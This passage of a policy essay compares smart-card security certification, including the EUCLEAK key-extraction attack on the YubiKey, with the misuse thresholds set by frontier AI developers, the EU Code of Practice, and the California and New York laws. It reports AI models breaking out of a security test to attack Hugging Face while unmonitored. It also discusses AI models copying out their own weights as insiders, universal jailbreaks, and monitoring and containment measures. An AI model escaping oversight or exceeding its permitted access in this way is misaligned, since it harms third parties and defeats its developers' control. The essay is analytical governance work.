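The second failure is worse for the certification system. In September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described how to extract a secret key from the Infineon chip in the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. When the chip signs a message, it picks a fresh secret number and calculates its inverse, a step similar to division. The time this took depended on the number, and an antenna held near the chip could pick up the difference. Anyone who recovers the number can work out the key and clone the device.

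Roche works at NinjaLab, a small security laboratory in Montpellier. Its researchers had no access to Infineon's confidential documents. According to NinjaLab, they learned how the software worked from another card with a similar chip, the Feitian A22, on which they could run their own programs. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024) quotes the paper as also counting slightly fewer than 30 certificate renewals without a full evaluation.

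The profile covered this threat, so its scope did not excuse the laboratories. The profile's description of inherent leakage mentions both emanations and differences in processing time. The faulty calculation was in Infineon's own library, and the profile treats support software that the manufacturer supplies with the chip as part of the product.

They also cannot easily say that the attack was too difficult. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), a public vulnerability record, lists physical access and expensive equipment as requirements. Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks* puts the equipment at €11,000, a modest sum by the standards of ENISA's tables. A generous estimate would allow experts more than four months to devise the attack, a week for another expert to repeat it, specialised equipment both times and two points for the substitute card.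 That gives 28 points, three short of the pass mark. A laboratory might score some factors differently, but the result is hard to reconcile with a certificate for resistance to high attack potential.

The evaluation files are confidential, so any account of why 80 evaluations missed the flaw is partly guesswork. If later evaluators relied on earlier results, there were fewer than 80 independent checks. Under the guidance, a laboratory evaluating a card built on a certified chip should not repeat the chip's evaluation, which saves money but carries any mistake into every product that uses the chip. Three person-months may also be too little to study a whole library closely. A restricted catalogue may encourage evaluators to test for the attacks it lists and to trust code that has already passed.

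Roche notes in his slides that NinjaLab had published a similar attack on a chip from another vendor, NXP, in 2021 and used it to clone Google's Titan security key. Two of the companies that wrote the profile had therefore sold certified chips with a weakness it named. In both cases an outside laboratory found the weakness when Common Criteria's own laboratories had not. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reports that a team at the consultancy NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to reproduce EUCLEAK.

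### Why rivals agreed to a strict scope

Demanding buyers best explain why the vendors wrote a demanding profile. Banks and governments order chips in large numbers and can insist on a certificate before they sign a contract. Vendors also advertise levels above what the profile requires. Infineon promoted the chip in the YubiKey 5 as suitable for certification up to EAL6, two levels above the minimum. A company would have little reason to pay for that if its customers cared only about price. Buyers can also drop a vendor's product. Biometric Update's *Side-channel vulnerability found in legacy Yubikey firmware* reports that Yubico replaced Infineon's cryptographic library with its own.

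Liability strengthens this demand, though less consistently. The profile protects information including the balance on stored-value cards. A customer who tampers with that balance is stealing from the issuer, so the issuer wants a chip that can resist the cardholder. British banks accepted weaker protection for customers' PINs in payment terminals, where somebody else could end up bearing the loss. Banks seem to demand strong security mostly where their own money is at risk, so the smart card industry shouldn't be credited with unusual public spirit.

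The small number of vendors made agreement easier. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics sponsored both the 2014 and 2025 versions, and companies that meet regularly can share sensitive attack methods under confidentiality agreements. A strict profile may also suit them commercially, because a newcomer has to match years of investment before it can sell to the same customers. But a small group can agree on a weak scope just as easily, and these vendors would probably have written a lax profile if buyers had been willing to accept one.

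The stability of the technology helps explain why the profile lasted, but it is a weaker explanation for why the profile was strict. The chips do much the same job as in 2007, and the basic ways to attack them have changed slowly enough that a new version every decade or so is sufficient. Eurosmart (2026) is already preparing a third version, but to add the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, not to address any new kind of attack.

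Frontier AI also has few vendors, but it lacks most of the other conditions. The people harmed by a misused model are usually not its customers, so buyers have less reason to pay for stronger safeguards against misuse. Frontier AI is also changing much faster than smart card chips do.

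## Frontier AI developers: each writes its own misuse scope

Frontier AI developers' closest equivalent to a shared protection profile is a set of promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. These promises specify very little of what a company's safety framework must contain, and each company can rewrite its framework at any time.

### The promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined by February 2025. According to *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, each signatory would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the companies also promised to set thresholds for unacceptable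 risk and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

Tech Monitor noted at the time that the companies had not agreed on a common definition of the thresholds and had only promised to take input from outsiders such as governments. A company can therefore keep its promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach. It can also leave a kind of misuse off its list, because a risk without a threshold never triggers the promise to stop.

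Governments considered a common list, but the companies wrote their own first. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons.

### Five frameworks side by side

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025. It identifies nine elements that the policies tend to share, including some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. It also finds substantial differences. Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks specific to particular domains over catastrophic ones, and xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores. The March 2025 edition described the same differences in nearly the same words,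 so the differences had apparently narrowed little in nine months.

METR has published reviews of individual companies' risk reports in 2026, but its comparison predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The table below uses Anthropic's July 2026 version and the 2025 editions of the other four developers.

| Company and edition | Misuse domains tracked | Attackers named | Left out | If a competitor acts first |
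|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; automated research, including weapons development | People with basic technical training; well-funded expert teams; top-tier states only at the automated research threshold | No threshold for cyberattacks, nuclear or radiological weapons, or persuasion | Anthropic commits to delays only if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
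| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Novices with some technical background; experts at the higher level | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons are only a research topic | OpenAI may lower its safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind, version 3, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Actors with low to medium resources, for weapons | Help to well-resourced states, in the weapons threshold | Adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures |
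| Meta, version 1.1, February 2025 | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Low- and moderate-skill actors for known weapons; skilled actors for the worst ones | Manipulation; nuclear weapons; harm the model does not uniquely make possible | No separate clause, but the "uniquely" test can have the same effect |
| xAI, August 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Malicious users in general | Manipulation; the focus is on events with over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | None clearly stated |

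All five companies track chemical and biological weapons, and most have an amateur in mind, but they define the amateur differently. Anthropic means someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks how much the model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google looks at the attacker's resources. Two companies could therefore get the same test results for the same model and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

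Anthropic's list is the most surprising because the company is known for its caution. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It listed cyberattacks separately for ongoing assessment, with no threshold yet. Version 3.4 (2026) has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons and no row for cyberattacks. The changelog calls the February rewrite comprehensive and refers readers to a separate post for the reasons, but it doesn't list either change. Anthropic does act on other risks through its usage policy and research. But when OpenAI gave its Astra model the company's highest cyber rating in September 2026, which requires stronger safeguards, Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold that would apply to a comparable model.

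### Clauses that depend on competitors

Most of the frameworks account for another company releasing a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another provider releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, as long as overall risk does not rise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also requires OpenAI to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

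The argument for these clauses is reasonable if anyone can already get the same help with a weapon from another company's model, because one company's refusal then protects few people and loses it customers. The argument is much weaker if the other model is less capable or available to only a few users. The company that would save money by lowering its safeguards also decides whether the models are comparable. Outsiders can at least check something in OpenAI's conditions, but very little in Google's clause, under which adoption may depend on what the rest of the field does.

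Common Criteria makes no exception for competitive pressure. A router maker that claims conformance to the network device profile must meet all of its requirements, even if a competitor sells an uncertified router at half the price. The profile can be this strict because government buyers ask for certificates, but few AI customers ask for anything similar.

A company can also narrow its scope by interpreting its own text. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" cyber rating, and safety experts said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that these applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past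 its own internal red lines* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, during which other OpenAI models reportedly operated on their own for days. That would seem to meet the condition. OpenAI's reading of its framework may well be correct, but OpenAI settled the question itself, whereas a national scheme would have done so under Common Criteria.

### Persuasion leaves one list, and manipulation enters another

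OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, tracked the risks of cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. The company could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. It rated GPT-4o and o1 "medium" for persuasion.

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of capabilities it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the update as focusing more sharply on the risks that matter most. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to undo. Propaganda usually works slowly and its effects are hard to measure, so it fits these criteria poorly. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations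 of influence operations. Goldman and Kahn (2025) described the change more bluntly in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, writing that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

The reason is coherent, but the replacement is weaker. A tracked capability has to pass a test before release, whereas a usage rule applies afterwards and mainly restrains customers who intend to obey it. OpenAI's investigators can catch some customers who break it, usually after the misuse has begun.

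In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after a competitor with similar products had judged the risk unsuitable for one. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google said that the addition built on its own research into how generative models manipulate people. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, published in July, names harmful manipulation as a risk to assess and probably had some influence on the timing.

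Anthropic has never had such a threshold. In a footnote in version 2.2, it acknowledges the potential risks of highly persuasive models but says the capability is not yet understood well enough to include.

In May 2026 manipulation reappeared in a different OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which groups its risk tiers under four headings: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) explains that the document shows how its practices align with California's law and the EU code, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. OpenAI therefore has a second list, written with regulators in mind, alongside the one it chose for itself.

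Anthropic also covers its legal obligations in separate documents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. He calls Anthropic's compliance framework weaker than its main policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. His complaint suggests that a document written for regulators can be broader in one respect and looser in another, so a reader needs both the framework and the main policy.

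### Which insiders Anthropic has to resist

Anthropic's safeguard standards are numbered and called AI Safety Levels. Level 3, or ASL-3, has one part on misuse by users and another on theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires strong protection against theft by attackers who don't work for a state.

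That version took effect on 14 May 2025 and changed one footnote. Previously, the security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning unusually capable employees who work for a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, a term that covers people with persistent access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its policy page.

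The changelog gives two reasons. First, the danger at this level is that many people with modest skills use an unguarded model to help build a weapon. Anthropic considers this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. Second, relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk.

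These reasons address the threat itself, which the USB working group did not do for some of its exclusions. Their weakness is that a single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would give everyone an unguarded model. Anthropic can patch a jailbreak, but it could not withdraw the stolen model. Its estimate of the likelihood may still be right, but the small number of employees is poor evidence for it if the group includes everyone with routine access.

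Eight days later Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic said it was applying the standard before it was sure that the model needed it. That voluntary step makes the episode look a little better, but the company had just made the standard easier to meet. Despite the exclusion, Anthropic's October 2024 plans included a programme to detect insider threats and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to weights.

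Version 3.4 covers insiders again, at the threshold for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry prevent even malicious employees with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from using a model to cause catastrophe. It does not promise to meet this goal alone. Its own, narrower plan is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and models.

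### The pause that became conditional

Anthropic's original September 2023 policy went further than anything the other companies had published. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

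On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

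The remaining commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable one, and will keep delaying until it loses its lead. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. In the most likely case, several companies are close in capability and some have poor safeguards. The policy does not require a delay then, but Anthropic says it would still strongly consider one.

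*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's defence posted in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. This is fair, but it also means the earlier promise was weaker than many readers had supposed.

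According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told the US securities regulator on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a document saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The old approach required Anthropic to have the matching safeguards or restrict further work once it reached a threshold, but any obligation to delay under version 3.4 depends first on what competitors are doing.

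In the same month, Anthropic still postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay. Companies can pause without having promised to, but without a promise, outsiders can't count on a pause or object when one doesn't happen.

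### Revisions after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face while undergoing a security test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced several changes and said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. Its most capable training runs now need monitoring that adds roughly 20% to their computing costs. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still rated Astra under the April 2025 framework.

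OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the practices that followed. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access, has teams of its strongest models try to break out of their own containment, and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

These changes are substantial, but they concern what models do on their own initiative and barely address misuse, because the incident involved no malicious customer. Anthropic last revised its policy on 8 July, just before the incident. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists five kinds of change to the policy since the previous report. They affect two thresholds and the rules on reporting and review, and none adds a domain of misuse.

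### A test for convenient exclusions

Outsiders can't see a company's motives for excluding a threat, but they can check three things. The first is whether the exclusion took effect shortly before the company would otherwise have had to meet the requirement. The second is whether the company published a reason, and whether that reason concerns the threat or only the cost of dealing with it. The third is whether a competitor with similar models covers the same threat, which would show that covering it is feasible. An exclusion that looks bad on two of these deserves the label "convenient" until the company explains it better, though the label doesn't mean the decision was wrong.

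| Change | Timing | Published reason | Does a rival cover it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops persuasion, April 2025 | A day before it released its o3 model, with earlier models one step below the limit | Yes, partly about the threat and partly about what is easy to measure | Not at first; Google from September 2025 | Borderline at first, convenient since September 2025 |
| Google adds manipulation, September 2025 | After the EU code appeared | Yes, its own research | Not applicable | Not an exclusion |
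| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | Eight days before its first ASL-3 launch | Yes, about the threat | No clear case | Not convenient, despite the timing |
| Anthropic makes its pause conditional, February 2026 | Two weeks after it said a threshold was becoming hard to rule out | Yes, about competition | Yes, on paper | Convenient |

The timing of OpenAI's change is suggestive, but there is no public evidence that o3 would have scored "high" on persuasion. Google's later threshold for manipulation counts more against OpenAI, as does OpenAI's own decision to cover manipulation once regulators were among its readers.

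Anthropic's insider exclusion has the worst timing of the four but still passes. Anthropic published a reason that anyone can dispute on its merits, and its competitors were not clearly stricter. For models near its weapons threshold, Google's framework recommended the second of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and protection against insiders begins at the third. Anthropic did not help its case by calling the revision "minor".

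The pause is a slightly different case, because Anthropic kept the threats on its list but changed what happens when it can't safeguard against them. On 10 February 2026 it wrote that confidently ruling out one of its AI research thresholds was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It was also getting closer to needing its next level of safeguards, which it had not yet fully defined. OpenAI and Meta both had frameworks under which they would stop development at their highest risk level until they had adequate safeguards, although OpenAI's had its own competitor clause. Anthropic's reason is serious and explained at length, but it depends on what competitors might do and would apply equally well to any expensive safeguard.

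The test has a large gap because it may pass an exclusion that every company shares. The Windows 2000 profile's assumption of a non-hostile user community would have passed in 1999 for this reason. Nuclear weapons are already close to being a shared exclusion, since only two of the five companies clearly track them. The test also depends on changelogs, so it is more likely to catch changes at companies that document their revisions, which is partly why Anthropic looks bad in two rows.

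### The developers' case for separate frameworks

The companies have good reasons to want their own documents, because their products and customers differ. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor users or withdraw the model, so it has to rely on limits to what the model can do. A company that sells access through its own servers can watch for abuse and block accounts. Nvidia and Cohere, which sell largely to businesses, have some reason to worry more about failures in particular industries than about amateur terrorists.

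Separate frameworks also let companies learn from each other's attempts. Anthropic found in its first year that testing models every three months led its teams to rush evaluations, so it lengthened the interval to six months. It later concluded that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. If a treaty or a shared profile had contained the three-month rule, changing it would have taken years. Anthropic revised its framework four times between February and July 2026, whereas the USB profile took seven years to reach version 1.0. Google's manipulation threshold is also an experiment, and other companies can copy it if it works.

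These arguments justify different safeguards more than different lists of threats. An epidemic started with a model's help is equally bad whichever company made the model. Learning from variety also requires a way to compare results. If OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools of 2021, and Google defines attackers by their resources, nobody can easily tell which threshold gives better warning. Companies could agree on which attackers and harms to consider while keeping their own methods.

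The strongest argument against a common list is that it could fall behind. A list agreed in 2024 would probably have missed some of the cyber capabilities that worried the companies two years later. But the companies' separate frameworks didn't always keep up either. Anthropic's framework still has no threshold for cyberattacks, and OpenAI began rewriting its own only after its models had attacked another company.

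Developers have begun to ask for common rules. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards, which it said could create shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for technical safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Mathur, these include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with regulators able to block a release or even internal training. Testers would need to know which harms to test for, and each developer currently defines those for its own models.

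## The EU Code of Practice and state laws: misuse scope set in public

The European Union has gone furthest in writing a public list of harms that testers could check a model against. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, this duty currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet this duty. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way.

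The Act defines systemic risk broadly. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Almost any serious misuse of a leading model might fit, so the Code had to specify which risks every developer must assess.

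### Thirteen experts hold the pen

The European Commission asked thirteen independent experts to draft the code. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Matthias Samwald chaired the working group on risk assessment. The opening consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354 more (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the chairs.

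The first draft of the Code appeared in November 2024, and participants had until 28 November to comment. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third in March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, about ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs said the Commission had appointed them nine months earlier. A collaborative protection profile normally takes two to five years.

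The chairs worked faster partly because they could read the comments and decide what to write without getting everyone's agreement. This also meant that outsiders could not always tell whose comments had prevailed. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, put the number of participants at nearly 1,000 and thought the Commission had mostly managed the process well. But they also cite experts from the working groups who saw a distinct lack of transparency from around the third draft, and a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the Commission.

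### From six risks to four

The drafts differ most visibly in the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory, and covers accidents |
| Cyberattacks | Compulsory | Compulsory, for large-scale and sophisticated attacks | Compulsory | Compulsory, for large-scale and sophisticated attacks |
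| Manipulation | Compulsory, including large-scale disinformation | Compulsory, without naming disinformation | Compulsory | Compulsory, for large populations or high-stakes decision-makers |
| Loss of control over a model | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Automated AI research | Compulsory, as a separate risk | Part of loss of control | No separate entry | Part of loss of control |
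| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional | Developers must consider it |
| Child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent | Open question | Developers must consider them | Optional | Developers must consider them |

The drafters were undecided about sexual images at first. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) asked participants how the list should treat them. The second draft put them in a separate list of risks to consider. It also set criteria for compulsory risks. Three of these are practical: major international frameworks recognise the risk, a model's developer can assess it, and earlier work has shown that aspects of it can be assessed.

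The last of these criteria favours risks that AI companies already test for, which is sensible if the aim is a list that developers can use immediately. But it gives companies some influence over the public list even if they don't lobby, since a harm that none of them has studied is less likely to qualify. The governments that wrote the requirements for USB sticks had a similar reason for leaving out attacks that laboratories could not test for repeatably.

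The third draft provoked the strongest objections because it moved discrimination to the optional list. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, the drafters seemed to think that risks to human rights were not among the main risks from powerful models' special capabilities. But Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act itself gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples of risks. A joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), protested against the move to make measures on child abuse material and intimate images voluntary. The Act's lead negotiators also sent the Commission a public letter.

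Some developers objected even to the short list. In its comments, *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, argued that the selected risks would shut smaller firms and researchers out of AI development. A small team that can build a model may struggle to test whether the model helps someone make a nerve agent. Nobody has publicly shown that industry asked for discrimination to come off the compulsory list, and the drafters had a legal argument for removing it.

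The final text is a compromise. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess four "specified" risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also list other possible risks, drawing on examples that include discrimination, privacy, mental health and both kinds of sexual image, and decide which are systemic.

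The final version still distinguishes somewhat between systemic risks, although Torchio and Goodger welcome it for no longer doing so. A developer can't drop any of the four specified risks, but it can consider child abuse material and conclude that the risk is not systemic. One test for a systemic risk is that it must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a developer could argue that this risk fails the test because much weaker image generators can already produce such material. The obligation to consider the risk is still useful, since the developer has to explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

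Discrimination matters less for misuse scope than the dispute suggests, because the second draft had already limited that risk to unintended bias. The loss of sexual images from the scope is more serious, because people make them deliberately.

### What the shared list added

The four compulsory risks fill gaps in several companies' own frameworks: nuclear weapons at Anthropic and OpenAI, manipulation at OpenAI and xAI, and cyberattacks at Anthropic. As a signatory, Anthropic must define risk tiers for cyberattacks, either in its main policy or in another document.

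OpenAI's later behaviour is the best evidence that this has an effect. The framework it wrote for regulators in May 2026 uses the Code's four risks as its headings, which brought manipulation back into OpenAI's documents.

Whenever a signatory changes its framework, the Code also requires it to add a changelog explaining how and why. The AI Office receives the unredacted version within five business days. The public gets a summary only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

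### What each developer still decides

A shared list of risks is only the first step of the assessment. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. It then compares the result with its own acceptance criteria. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards or restrict the model and assess the risk again before proceeding.

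A risk tier is a level of capability at which a risk becomes more serious. The Code requires tiers to be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's current capabilities. Developers set the tiers, decide which are acceptable, add an "appropriate" safety margin, and justify their choices.

One developer might set its first biological tier at a model that helps a science graduate make a known pathogen, while another sets its first tier at a model that helps an expert team design a new one. The same model could reach the first developer's tier but not the second's. Both developers would have assessed the compulsory risk, and both could comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

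The drafters had hoped for a common scale. The first draft raised the question of whether a standard for severity tiers was already forming. The second called for tiers to be, where possible, on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", and proposed performance indicators that would show whether a company had kept each promise. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the indicators. The final text has no common scale, most likely because the science of measuring these risks was too young for one, though leaving the matter open also suited companies that already had their own tiers.

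When evaluators try to draw out a model's full abilities, the Code requires them to match the skills of the "misuse actors" in the developer's scenarios. This is sensible, because a test by someone less skilled than the likely attacker shows little. But the developer writes the scenarios, so it decides how much money, training and time the imagined attackers have. A company that considered only amateurs would have trouble defending its choice, because the Code's text on weapons covers both lowering barriers for newcomers and increasing the harm that capable attackers can do.

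**The thieves.** The Code is more exact about people who try to steal a model. Each developer must set a security goal naming the attackers it intends to resist, and these must include two groups:

- outsiders who do not work for a state, roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with substantial infrastructure but no existing access to the company;
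- insiders, a group that includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

This comes closest to the attack potential in a protection profile, and resembles Visa's old cost threshold for card terminals. But the €1 million figure applies to the whole operation, and copying the result costs an attacker almost nothing. State intelligence services are not on the compulsory list, so a developer must include them only if it expects them to attack, and any developer of a leading model probably should.

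The insider clause makes it hard for developers to exclude a whole group of insiders, as Anthropic had done with "sophisticated" ones two months earlier. But the Code lets developers introduce protections in stages as models become more capable, and its main measures against insiders, such as background checks and staff training, are fairly ordinary.

The Code has its own exclusions. A developer need not protect a model from theft if a more capable model's weights are free for anyone to download, on the reasoning that a thief would gain nothing. Each new open model therefore removes the security duty for every less capable model, including other companies' models. The Code also lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older reference model. The reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code existed and never passed the Code's full assessment, provided the developer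 knows the older model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

### Signatures and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The page includes a note that some signatures take time to appear, but no explanation for the fall.

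xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright, which do not affect misuse scope. Meta refused to sign at all, as Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported. The list also lacks Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, although Zhipu had made the Seoul commitments. Several of these absentees publish their models' weights, so they would find it hardest to promise safeguards against misuse.

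The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. These powers include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's page from September 2026 describes a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, for applying the Code consistently, but mentions no investigation, fine or recall. This is weak evidence that the Commission has not used its powers, since a request for information could easily stay confidential.

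OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the powers began. The Code requires a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI had signed the Code, so this kind of incident seems an obvious early test of whether the Office checks the reports it receives.

### Catastrophe defined in American statutes

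California chose to put the threats in the law itself. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

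- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the gang is providing human oversight, so the attack seems to fall outside the statute's cyber clause however much damage it does. The Code would count the same attack if it were large and sophisticated enough. Manipulation does not appear in the statute.

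The statute also excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore defend its model's help with a weapon by pointing to a textbook that gives similar information, but not by pointing to a competitor's model. Some company frameworks leave the second defense open.

Within this definition, each large developer sets its own thresholds and must publish a framework that describes them, how it assesses them and how it uses outside assessors. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. A company can therefore comply with lax thresholds as long as it follows them.

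The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on disclosure instead of a ban. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with the usual 15 days under SB 53.

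### Auditors and the lists they would check

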